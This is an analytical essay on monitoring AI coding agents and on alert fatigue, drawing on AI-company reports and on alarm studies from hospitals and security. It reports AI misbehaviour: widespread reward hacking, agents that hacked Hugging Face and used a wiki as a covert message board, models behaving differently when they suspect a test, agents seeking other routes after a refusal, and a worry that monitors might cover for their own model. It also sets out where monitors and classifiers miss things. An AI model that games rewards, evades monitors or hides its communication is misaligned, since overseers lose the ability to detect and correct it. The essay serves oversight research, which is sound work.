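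When a monitor detects fewer bad sessions, the absence of a flag can lose more of its value as evidence than a flag does. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, and its detection rate falls from 90% to 60% because a new agent writes less down. If 100 of 10,000 sessions are bad, precision falls from 48% to 38%, which a reviewer might attribute to chance. Meanwhile, the number of bad sessions without a flag rises from 10 to 40. The likelihood ratio of a flag falls by a third, but the absence of a flag now multiplies the odds that a session is bad by 0.40 instead of 0.10, so it is much less reassuring.

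*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's warning that if future models show similar declines, the company would soon be much less confident that its current systems could detect many forms of misalignment. Outsiders will have trouble following the decline, though. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish results on how well monitors detect harmful behaviour and how much the chain of thought helps. The companies use different tasks, set-ups and measures, so their detection rates can't be compared directly.

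### When a true remark becomes common

Some remarks in an agent's reasoning are natural to flag. For example, if a model writes that it may be in a test, its good behaviour in that test is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses awareness of being tested alongside external validity, which is whether a test's results hold outside the test.

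Suppose researchers run 2,000 tests and want to find the 100 in which a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. The model remarks on being tested in 80 of those 100 runs and in 95 of the other 1,900. The remark therefore has a likelihood ratio of 16, and 46% of the runs that contain it are among the 100.

Now suppose a later model makes the remark almost by habit, in 95 of the 100 suspect runs and 1,520 of the other 1,900. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.2, and only 6% of the runs with the remark are suspect, compared with 5% of all runs. The remark is always correct, because every run is a test, but it is nearly useless for finding the runs in which the suspicion made a difference.

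The same remark could still be good evidence of whether a session is a test. If the later model makes it in 80% of tests and 1% of real sessions, the remark distinguishes tests from real use very well. But this doesn't help the people running the tests, because they already know which sessions are tests.

OpenAI measured how often two models from 2025 judged that they were being evaluated. In standard tests, GPT-5 did so about 10% of the time and GPT-5.1 about 4% of the time, which is rare enough for remarks to that effect to be worth flagging. The rates were substantially lower in evaluations that resembled ordinary use. Rates from 2025 models are a weak guide to late-2026 models, so a team that flags these remarks should measure the rate again for each new model.

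If the remark becomes common, a monitor could flag only reasoning that cites the possible test as grounds for choosing one action over another. Such reasoning should appear less often in runs where the suspicion didn't affect the model's actions, although this check works only if the model writes its reasons down.

### Probes on a model's internal activity

A probe avoids some of the dependence on written reasoning. It reads a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. In a simple version, researchers average the activations over examples of cheating, average them over honest examples, and subtract:

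direction = average for cheating − average for honest work

The probe then measures how far the activations in a new session point in that direction, and raises a flag when the result passes a threshold. This takes very little computation, so a probe can run on every token while the agent is still working. Having a language model read each session is slower and costs more.

In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used this method with simple artificial pieces of code. It found a direction that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it. The probes caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and they worked on data well beyond their training examples. Goodfire suggests using them, for example, to pause a run and stop a hack in progress.

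To check what the direction represents, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One described computer makers who design processors to run fast only during speed tests. Another described a machine-learning system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. These passages are good evidence that the direction has something to do with gaming a measure and isn't just a quirk of the artificial code.

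They also show how false flags can arise, since both passages only describe cheating. An agent that is repairing an exploitable test, or summarising an article about benchmark fraud, may well activate the same direction. A probe's score also comes without an explanation, so a reviewer has to read the session to find out what caused it. For both reasons, a probe seems better suited to choosing sessions for another monitor than to interrupting a person.

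Published rates for probes aren't obviously better than those for monitors that read text. Raghav's probe for leaked secrets, at its looser threshold, had a likelihood ratio of about 16. Probes are attractive mainly because they use different evidence and may therefore make different mistakes.

When Goodfire tested three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max), it also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its broad definition included solutions copied from memory, reasoning about hidden tests, and signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. At the 96% rate, a perfect detector would flag 96 of every 100 runs. All of those flags would be correct, but an engineer couldn't use them to decide which runs to read.

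The flags could still help if the engineer counted them by task. A task on which every run cheats probably has a faulty grader or no honest solution. Goodfire proposes finding such tasks with probes and fixing them before training continues. The engineer would then read the high flag rate as a sign of a few broken tasks instead of thousands of bad runs.

### Flags for unusual behaviour

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like from records of past sessions and flags whatever differs enough from it, so it does not need a description of misbehaviour. It might compare sessions by the number of commands, the websites an agent contacts, or a statistical summary of many such things.

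Open-ended monitoring can catch problems that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees tried a model trained to work on long tasks, it failed in ways that existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, then built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories (the complete sequence of an agent's actions) before restoring limited access. A monitor with a fixed list of questions could easily have missed those failures if they were not on the list.

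Unusual behavior isn't necessarily harmful, and a new model can make ordinary work look unusual to a detector. Suppose an old model runs an average of 100 commands per session, and the counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. A detector that flags any session with more than 160 commands, three standard deviations above average, will flag about 14 of every 10,000 harmless sessions.

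Now the organisation installs a more persistent model that averages 120 commands. The same limit is only two standard deviations above this average, so the detector flags about 228 harmless sessions in 10,000. At an average of 140, it would flag nearly 1,600. If five bad sessions in 10,000 also exceed the limit with each model, precision falls from 26% with the old model to 2% with the 120-command model, even though the new model may misbehave no more than the old one.

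Retraining the detector on the new model's sessions brings the number of flags back down, but the detector also stops flagging whatever the new model commonly does, including any common misbehaviour. In Goodfire's worst case, 96% of runs contained reward hacking, so a detector trained on those runs would treat cheating as normal and flag the honest runs as anomalies.

Having people read a sample of the new flags before retraining would be safer. If nearly all of them show longer but legitimate work, raising the limit is reasonable. If they show a new kind of cheating, the flags are correct, and the organisation should write a specific check for the behaviour before it becomes part of the baseline.

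### What a second stage can and cannot remove

The system OpenAI described in October 2026 has four automated stages, starting with probes, before a flag reaches a person. OpenAI's March description centred on a strong language model reading nearly every coding session. Adding stages can greatly reduce false flags, but the reduction is smaller if the stages make the same mistakes.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000,000 sessions and 1,000 are bad. The first stage catches 95% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

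bad sessions flagged = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

harmless sessions flagged = 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980

Precision after the first stage is 950 / 20,930, or 4.5%. The second stage reads only those 20,930 sessions. In separate tests, it caught 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, it leaves:

bad sessions flagged = 0.90 × 950 = 855

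harmless sessions flagged = 0.05 × 19,980 = 999

Of the 1,854 sessions still flagged, 855 are bad, so precision is now 46%. The second stage removed 95% of the false flags, but it also removed the flags from 95 bad sessions.

Independence is a strong assumption. The 19,980 harmless sessions reach the second stage because they look bad in some way, and whatever led one monitor to flag them may lead another to do the same. If the second stage also flags half of them, 9,990 false flags remain and precision is 855 / 10,845, or 8%. At ten minutes a flag, reviewers would need about 1,800 hours to read them all, instead of about 310.

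| Share of the first stage's false flags that the second stage keeps | False flags remaining | Precision | Flags read per bad session found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 999 | 46% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 1,998 | 30% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 3,996 | 18% | 5.7 |
| 50% | 9,990 | 8% | 12.7 |
| 90% | 17,982 | 4.5% | 22 |

In the last row, the second stage discards a tenth of the flags on bad sessions and a tenth of those on harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, the same as if it discarded flags at random.

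Overlap between the stages helps catch bad sessions, because a session has to be flagged twice to reach a person. With complete overlap, the chain would find 900 bad sessions instead of 855. If the organisation instead sent a person every session that *either* stage flagged, it would want as little overlap as possible, so that each stage could catch bad sessions that the other missed.

The deliberate tests in OpenAI's March account show how false flags can pass through any number of review stages. If an employee carries out an attack to test the monitor, the session contains a real attack, so every model that reads the transcript should flag it. The evidence that the session is harmless is elsewhere, perhaps in a list of planned tests, and a later stage that can check that list will easily remove the flag. Adding different evidence is therefore likely to help more than adding another model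 that reads the same transcript.

Using the same kind of model throughout carries a similar risk. In the March system, GPT-5.4 Thinking could review agents that ran on GPT-5.4. Someone at OpenAI who worked on the monitoring said the company also checks each session with several monitors, including older models, partly out of worry that a model might cover for itself. Different models may share fewer errors, but an organisation should measure the overlap before relying on that.

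Reviewers could check fairly easily how often the second stage repeats the first stage's errors by taking 200 of the first stage's false flags and counting how many the second stage keeps. If it keeps ten, the figure that assumes the two stages err independently is about right. If it keeps 100, the organisation needs a different second stage.

OpenAI tests its October system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams (testers who play the attacker) try to defeat it. Recorded incidents and attacks help estimate how well the system detects real problems. The audits are the best of these for studying shared false flags, because most false flags come from ordinary work.

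A monitor cannot flag sessions it never sees. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's statement that its chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the incident METR investigated. If a monitor detects 95% of the bad sessions it reads but only 80% of bad sessions pass through it, it catches 76% of all bad sessions. Even a monitor that covers 99.9% of all traffic may cover a smaller share of *bad* sessions, because these may be more common in unusual local set-ups that it doesn't cover.

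### What an AI investigator chooses to report

After a serious flag, someone has to work out what happened. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent about $400,000 on AI models to analyse the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI had to raise its limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. METR warned that the AI agents doing the analysis may have made errors it hadn't caught.

An investigator's report is also a kind of flag. It selects a few facts from an enormous record and leaves out the rest, so an investigator can find the right facts and still fail to report them. A benchmark from autumn 2026 measured this with a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. Human investigators had already published the logs and a report. The benchmark gave twelve models the logs, with the human analysis removed, and up to two hours to work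 out what had happened.

Each model had to write a report of 2,500 to 3,000 words. The creators took 38 findings from the human report and had Claude Fable 5.1 grade how many each model covered. Coverage made up 70% of the score and the quality of the opening summary 30%.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, although several of its runs switched partway to the older Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6% and GPT-6 Astra only 38.4%. The creators then asked some of the models for a longer, 5,000-word report. Astra's coverage rose by six percentage points, and the next largest gain was three. Astra had evidently found things in the logs that it left out of the shorter report.

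Prioritising explains only part of Astra's low score. Coverage counts for 70%, so six more points of coverage would add about four to the total, but Astra was 13 points behind Opus 5. The word limit was also rather tight, because a faulty word count had led the creators to set it below the roughly 5,000 words of prose in the relevant part of the human report. Still, people investigating a real incident will often be short of time, and a finding on page 40 may be of little use to them.

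OpenAI's models were much less likely than other companies' models to conclude that the agents came from an AI company. To test whether they were protecting OpenAI, the creators altered the logs to make the agents look like Anthropic's. OpenAI's models did about as badly on that version, and the creators found no statistically significant evidence that the models were protecting either company. Whatever the cause, an organisation that used only these models as investigators could receive several reports that agreed with one another and all left out where the agents came from.

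## What happens to a reviewer's attention as flags accumulate?

Flags that survive every automated stage go to a person, and people respond less to flags as more of them arrive. This decline, usually called alert fatigue, has at least four causes. Reviewers may stop noticing a flag that always looks the same (habituation). They may ignore flags because earlier ones were false (learned distrust). They may have too much other work. Or they may look at every flag and still miss the bad item, because bad items are so rare that reviewers no longer expect one. A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. For example, redesigning a warning can reduce habituation, but it won't make reviewers trust an alarm that is usually wrong.

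### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response through repetition alone, so it can happen even if every flag is correct. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with more repeats.

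In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) tested whether fatigue could explain why brain responses to repeated warnings weaken. They showed 22 people in a scanner 20 warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots six times each, mixed with 20 screenshots that appeared only once. Responses to the repeated images fell steadily over all six showings, but in almost every brain region the new screenshots still drew a stronger response than the last showing of the old images. Fatigue would have weakened responses to both. In most regions, responses to warnings faded about as fast as responses to ordinary screenshots, so the warnings' alarming content did little to prevent the decline.

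In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues showed each of 15 people 40 warnings four times a day over a working week. Half of the warnings never changed, and the other half varied in colour, symbol or movement. On average, a person's eyes paused on a warning 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

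To find out whether this affects what people do, the same researchers ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. A warning before each download listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they should refuse, such as charging their credit card or selling their browsing data. They saw fewer than five warnings a day, and about a third of the warnings included one of the four.

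At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while students whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning multiplied the odds of refusal by about 0.97. Over the roughly 71 warnings a typical student saw, that would reduce odds of 8 to 1 to little better than even.

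Habituation may explain only part of the fall. Students who installed a risky app came to no harm, so they may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. But that was true in both groups, and the researchers assigned students to groups at random, so the 21-point gap is good evidence that changing the warnings' appearance made a difference. The 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings could come from learned distrust, boredom, or habituation that the new designs didn't prevent.

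### Learned distrust

People learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) measured how closely people's responses follow an alarm's precision, the share of its alarms that are true. In the first of four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system checked the finished product. For every group, the system caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Only the base rate of bad containers differed between the five groups, so their alarms had a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Students couldn't check whether an alarm was true.

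By the second half of the experiment, students in the 10% group responded to only about 16% of alarms, while students in the 70% and 90% groups responded to almost all. But individual students differed greatly. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had found a more uniform pattern, in which about 90% of people matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and a person answers a random quarter of them, they catch only a quarter of the real problems and make the right decision 62.5% of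 the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). They would be right 75% of the time if they ignored every alarm.

Ignoring alarms can therefore be a sensible choice. If p is the precision, answering an alarm that nobody can check is worthwhile only when:

cost of a missed problem > cost of a wasted response × (1 − p) / p

When only 10% of alarms signal a real problem, responding to them is worthwhile only if missing a problem is more than nine times as bad as responding to a false alarm. In the experiment, the penalty for either mistake was two points, so the students who ignored the alarms were right. In a real plant, a missed problem may do far more harm than a wasted response, and ignoring alarms could be disastrous.

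Most of this distrust disappeared when people could check. In the second experiment, 80 students could look up the true state of a container, which took about eight seconds. Even in the 10% group, students checked nearly every alarm, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. But checking took time from their other work. Students whose alarms were true half the time or less placed about 61 supply orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. The result is encouraging for AI oversight, because a flag usually comes with a transcript that the reviewer can read. But reading an agent's session takes much longer than eight seconds, and the reviewer doesn't always reach the right answer.

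False alarms may also change what people do when no alarm sounds. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting on an alarm, from *reliance*, leaving things alone while the alarm is silent. Manzey and colleagues found roughly the expected pattern, in which false alarms weaken compliance and missed problems weaken reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) got a different result in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They had 32 students steer with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. One group's alarm caught every fault but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. These students steered worse even before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they kept checking the gauge, although a silent alarm always meant that nothing was wrong. An alarm that missed 32 of 40 faults weakened only students' reliance on its silence, not their compliance when it sounded.

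This is fairly weak evidence, with about eight students in each group. If the result holds for AI monitors, it is a problem for loose ones, which are most useful for showing which sessions a reviewer can skip. Reviewers who have seen thousands of false flags may not trust the monitor when it raises none.

### Workload

In their last two experiments, Manzey and colleagues tested separately how the effort of checking alarms and the amount of other work affected students' responses. Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds made little difference, but adding a third task had a large effect. When only 10% of alarms were correct, students with the third task went back to ignoring most of them, although the alarms were as accurate as before and students could still check them.

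Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee coding agents must pursue their own goal while granting permissions, judging the agent's choices and foreseeing the consequences, using information that arrives faster than they can read it.

Refusing can also take more work than approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. A user who objects to the whole idea, not just one command, may therefore have to refuse several times. The study suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

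Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. The paper attributes this choice to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have had to answer.

In 31 of the reports, the prompt contained too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script. More time or attention would not have helped a user who saw only the prompt.

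### Rare targets

A reviewer who is rested, unhurried and willing to check every flag can still miss bad items because they are rare. In the best-known study of this effect, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. The tools were no harder to see, but volunteers who rarely found one gave up the search sooner.

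Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were slips of the hand by volunteers who had pressed "no" hundreds of times in a row. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. In the same year, Wolfe's group found that the effect persisted in more realistic luggage searches. The group attributed the misses to people wanting more evidence before they said "yes", not to a reduced ability to see the target. An undo button on approval prompts would probably help reviewers who approve a command by accident, but it can't help a reviewer who still believes the command was safe.

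Rarity makes reviewers stop looking too soon after they open a flag, whereas distrust keeps them from opening it at all. The chemical-plant experiments couldn't detect reviewers stopping too soon because the check always gave the right answer. Reading an agent's transcript is much more like searching a cluttered picture than like making that check. Bad items are probably also rarer among approval prompts than the tools were in Wolfe's hardest condition, but reading a command is a different task, so the 30% can't be assumed to apply.

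People can also check the wrong thing, even when they have seen few flags. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied a lot. A shorter queue would not have helped, because they needed to know what evidence to look for.

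### One dangerous command among the approval prompts

All four causes were present in Anthropic's August 2026 study of approval prompts. The prompts looked alike, nearly all were harmless, the testers had coding work to do, and each tester saw only one dangerous command.

The vendor ran the study with 1,053 paid testers in an environment built for it. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. The dangerous command never ran, even when a tester approved it.

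Testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode's classifier, the monitor that answers approval prompts in the user's place, blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
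| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect both fatigue and differences in who reached a 50th prompt, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say that the vendor assigned session length at random.

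Suppose careful testers block 25% of dangerous commands, hasty ones block 3%, and neither rate changes over time. The overall rate would fall from 17% to 5% if the share of careful testers fell from 64% to 9%. A shift that large seems unlikely, so some of the decline probably comes from individual testers blocking less, but a smaller shift could easily account for part of it. The vendor could settle this by choosing at random, for each tester, whether the dangerous command appears as the fifth prompt or the 55th, and counting the testers who quit in between.

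Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, so fatigue that builds up during a session explains only a small part of the gap between people and the classifier. Testers may have brought habits from earlier coding work. They may not have recognised the commands as dangerous, or may not have cared, since the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic published no comparison that separates these explanations, but it could have asked other testers whether each of the same commands was dangerous. Their answers would show whether the original testers lacked the knowledge to recognise the danger or lacked the attention or motivation to act on it.

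Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The study doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. Still, the set-up can't explain the whole gap. Even if real users were three times as attentive as the testers, they would stop about 41% of such commands, less than half the share the classifier stopped.

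### What real use adds

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for permission prompts is weak evidence of inattention when nearly all commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, catching every dangerous command instead of none lowers a reviewer's approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Users who change their minds about harmless commands could easily lower it by more than that.

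Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so people who use Claude Code are evidently willing to say no. But a plan can be unsatisfactory in many harmless ways, and a user may reject one just to ask for a different approach. Users might reject plans this often because they read them more carefully, or because plans more often contain something to object to. Both could be true, since people probably look harder when they often find something. Neither explanation shows that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

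Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts annoy people. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad, with 5% of users allowing any command and 43% allowing any use of a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

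Reviewers who turn off prompts may still be paying attention. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than other users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped answering routine prompts to watch for trouble, although the data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

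Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level tested.

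These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, and the safety systems flagged all ten. If they flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful sessions would make up 6.3% and 2.4% of those flagged, although the two modes were equally harmful. The systems might well flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, because those sessions can run longer and include attempts that the classifier blocked. Anthropic could remove this doubt by publishing the number of harmful sessions per 10,000 in each mode.

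Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. People in manual sessions didn't necessarily read every command, either. If a user had a rule allowing all Python commands, a harmful script could run without a prompt, whereas auto mode suspends such rules. Some of the extra harm in manual sessions may come from prompts that never appeared rather than prompts that people misread. The comparison is reasonable evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval as many people use it, but it is a poor measure of attention.

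### When a program answers the prompts

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. A false flag therefore usually makes the agent retry once, without needing the user's attention.

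The classifier doesn't habituate, but it makes other mistakes. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that an earlier version had missed. In most cases, that version had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

In a separate test described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers gave Claude Code 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, in how risky the task was and how much it could affect. Auto mode blocked 27 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (a 19.0% detection rate) and 22 of 111 that didn't (a 19.8% false-positive rate). The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, meaning that a block in those scenarios carried no information about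 whether the agent had overstepped.

The test used an older model, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Even so, the contrast with 89% suggests that the classifier's advantage over people depends heavily on how obvious the danger is. Nobody seems to have tested people on the ambiguous scenarios, where they might do better than the classifier because they know what they meant to ask for.

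Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepts that asking people for approval every few steps won't keep them safe, but wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, and still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

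### What a shorter queue would cure

Reducing the number of flags should lower reviewers' workload. It should also reduce habituation, because reviewers see fewer repeats and have longer to recover between them. How it affects their distrust of flags and their detection of rare targets depends on which flags are removed. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 flags a week, of which 100 are true, and the organisation wants to cut the total to 200.

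| Change to the queue | Flags left | True flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Remove 800 false flags | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Send a random fifth | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Have a program settle the clear cases | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |

Removing only false flags helps with all four causes. The reviewer has fewer flags to read, has good reason to trust them more, and finds a bad item in half of them. Sending the reviewer a random fifth of the flags saves just as much work, but the flags are still as unreliable, and bad items still as rare among them, as before.

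In the last row, a program blocks 95 of the bad items and clears 705 of the harmless ones, leaving a person to judge the rest. Only one in 40 of the remaining flags is true, so true flags are rarer than before and reviewers trust the flags less. If reviewers missed items at the rates in Wolfe's experiment, they would miss about a quarter of the bad items left, compared with 16% in the original queue.

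That may still be a good trade, because the program settles most items itself and the reviewer misses about one a week (a quarter of five) instead of 16 (16% of 100). But the remaining items are the ones the program couldn't settle, so they may be harder than average, and the reviewer gets little practice with them. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as an old irony of automation: the more a system handles by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

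An organisation that automates the clear cases therefore shouldn't assume that reviewers will be more alert because they have less to do. It could allow more time for each remaining flag, show the evidence that would settle it, or mix in test cases with known answers so that reviewers stay familiar with bad items. Changing the look of the flags would be easier, but it addresses only habituation, which may be the smallest problem in a queue of 200 flags with five bad items.

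## What have hospitals, industrial plants and security teams learned from alarms that are mostly false?

Hospitals, industrial plants and computer security teams have found many ways to reduce alarms, but they have seldom shown that patients, plants or networks were safer afterwards. Their records also show that a few settings, patients or machines can produce a large share of all alarms, so a handful of changes can remove many of them without a better detector.

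### Two and a half million alarms in a month

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive-care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

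Four nurse scientists checked all 12,671 alarms of six types that warn of abnormal heart rhythms, and judged 88.8% of them false. The rate varied greatly by type, from about 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm. A nurse who knew only the average would trust ventricular fibrillation alarms too little and ventricular bradycardia alarms too much.

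One patient, whose heartbeat registered weakly on most of the sensors, produced 5,725 (45%) of the checked alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false.

Many true alarms needed no response either. Monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, and 502 were true. One patient had 334 of the true ones, and an implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Excluding the patient with the device, there were nearly 300 of these alarms for each one that needed treatment. Staff could not safely ignore any of them, because all 12 that needed treatment were life-threatening.

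Some of the alarms resulted from the hospital's own settings. About a third of the checked alarms were for a rhythm that guidelines say needs no treatment. The manufacturer had set that alarm to a silent message, but the hospital had made it audible. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the alarm for the patient's known irregular rhythm, so the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

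The monitors often recorded evidence that an alarm was false but did not display it. They recorded seven views of the heart's electrical signal and displayed two. Brushing one's teeth could make six of the views look like a deadly rhythm while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. Drew and colleagues therefore want monitors to check all seven views before raising an alarm. Their study did not count missed emergencies, so it gives the monitors' precision but not their detection rate.

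### Reminders that ask the same question again

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to find out which kind of burden makes clinicians ignore alerts. They studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a vaccine was due) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

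Clinicians who saw more patients accepted about as many reminders as those who saw fewer. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. The rate was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year.

If the extra reminders caused the fall in acceptance, sending more could reduce the total number accepted. A clinician who got six reminders per visit instead of three would accept each one about a third as often, and roughly 30% fewer in total. The study can't establish that the reminders caused the fall, because clinicians who get more of them may also have harder cases. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for patients' recorded illnesses, but not for time pressure or interruptions.

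The case for dropping repeated alerts is stronger. About 32% of drug warnings and 26% of reminders were repeats. After clinicians overrode a drug warning, they overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. Dropping those repeats would have changed almost no decisions, although nobody checked whether the original decisions were right.

The study found little sign of habituation. Of six new reminders, only one, for flu vaccination, was accepted less often after an early peak, probably because patients had been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are a weak test, though, and these clinicians had already seen thousands of similar messages. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

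The timing of alerts may matter as much as their number. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason.

### A sepsis alert and its replacement

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

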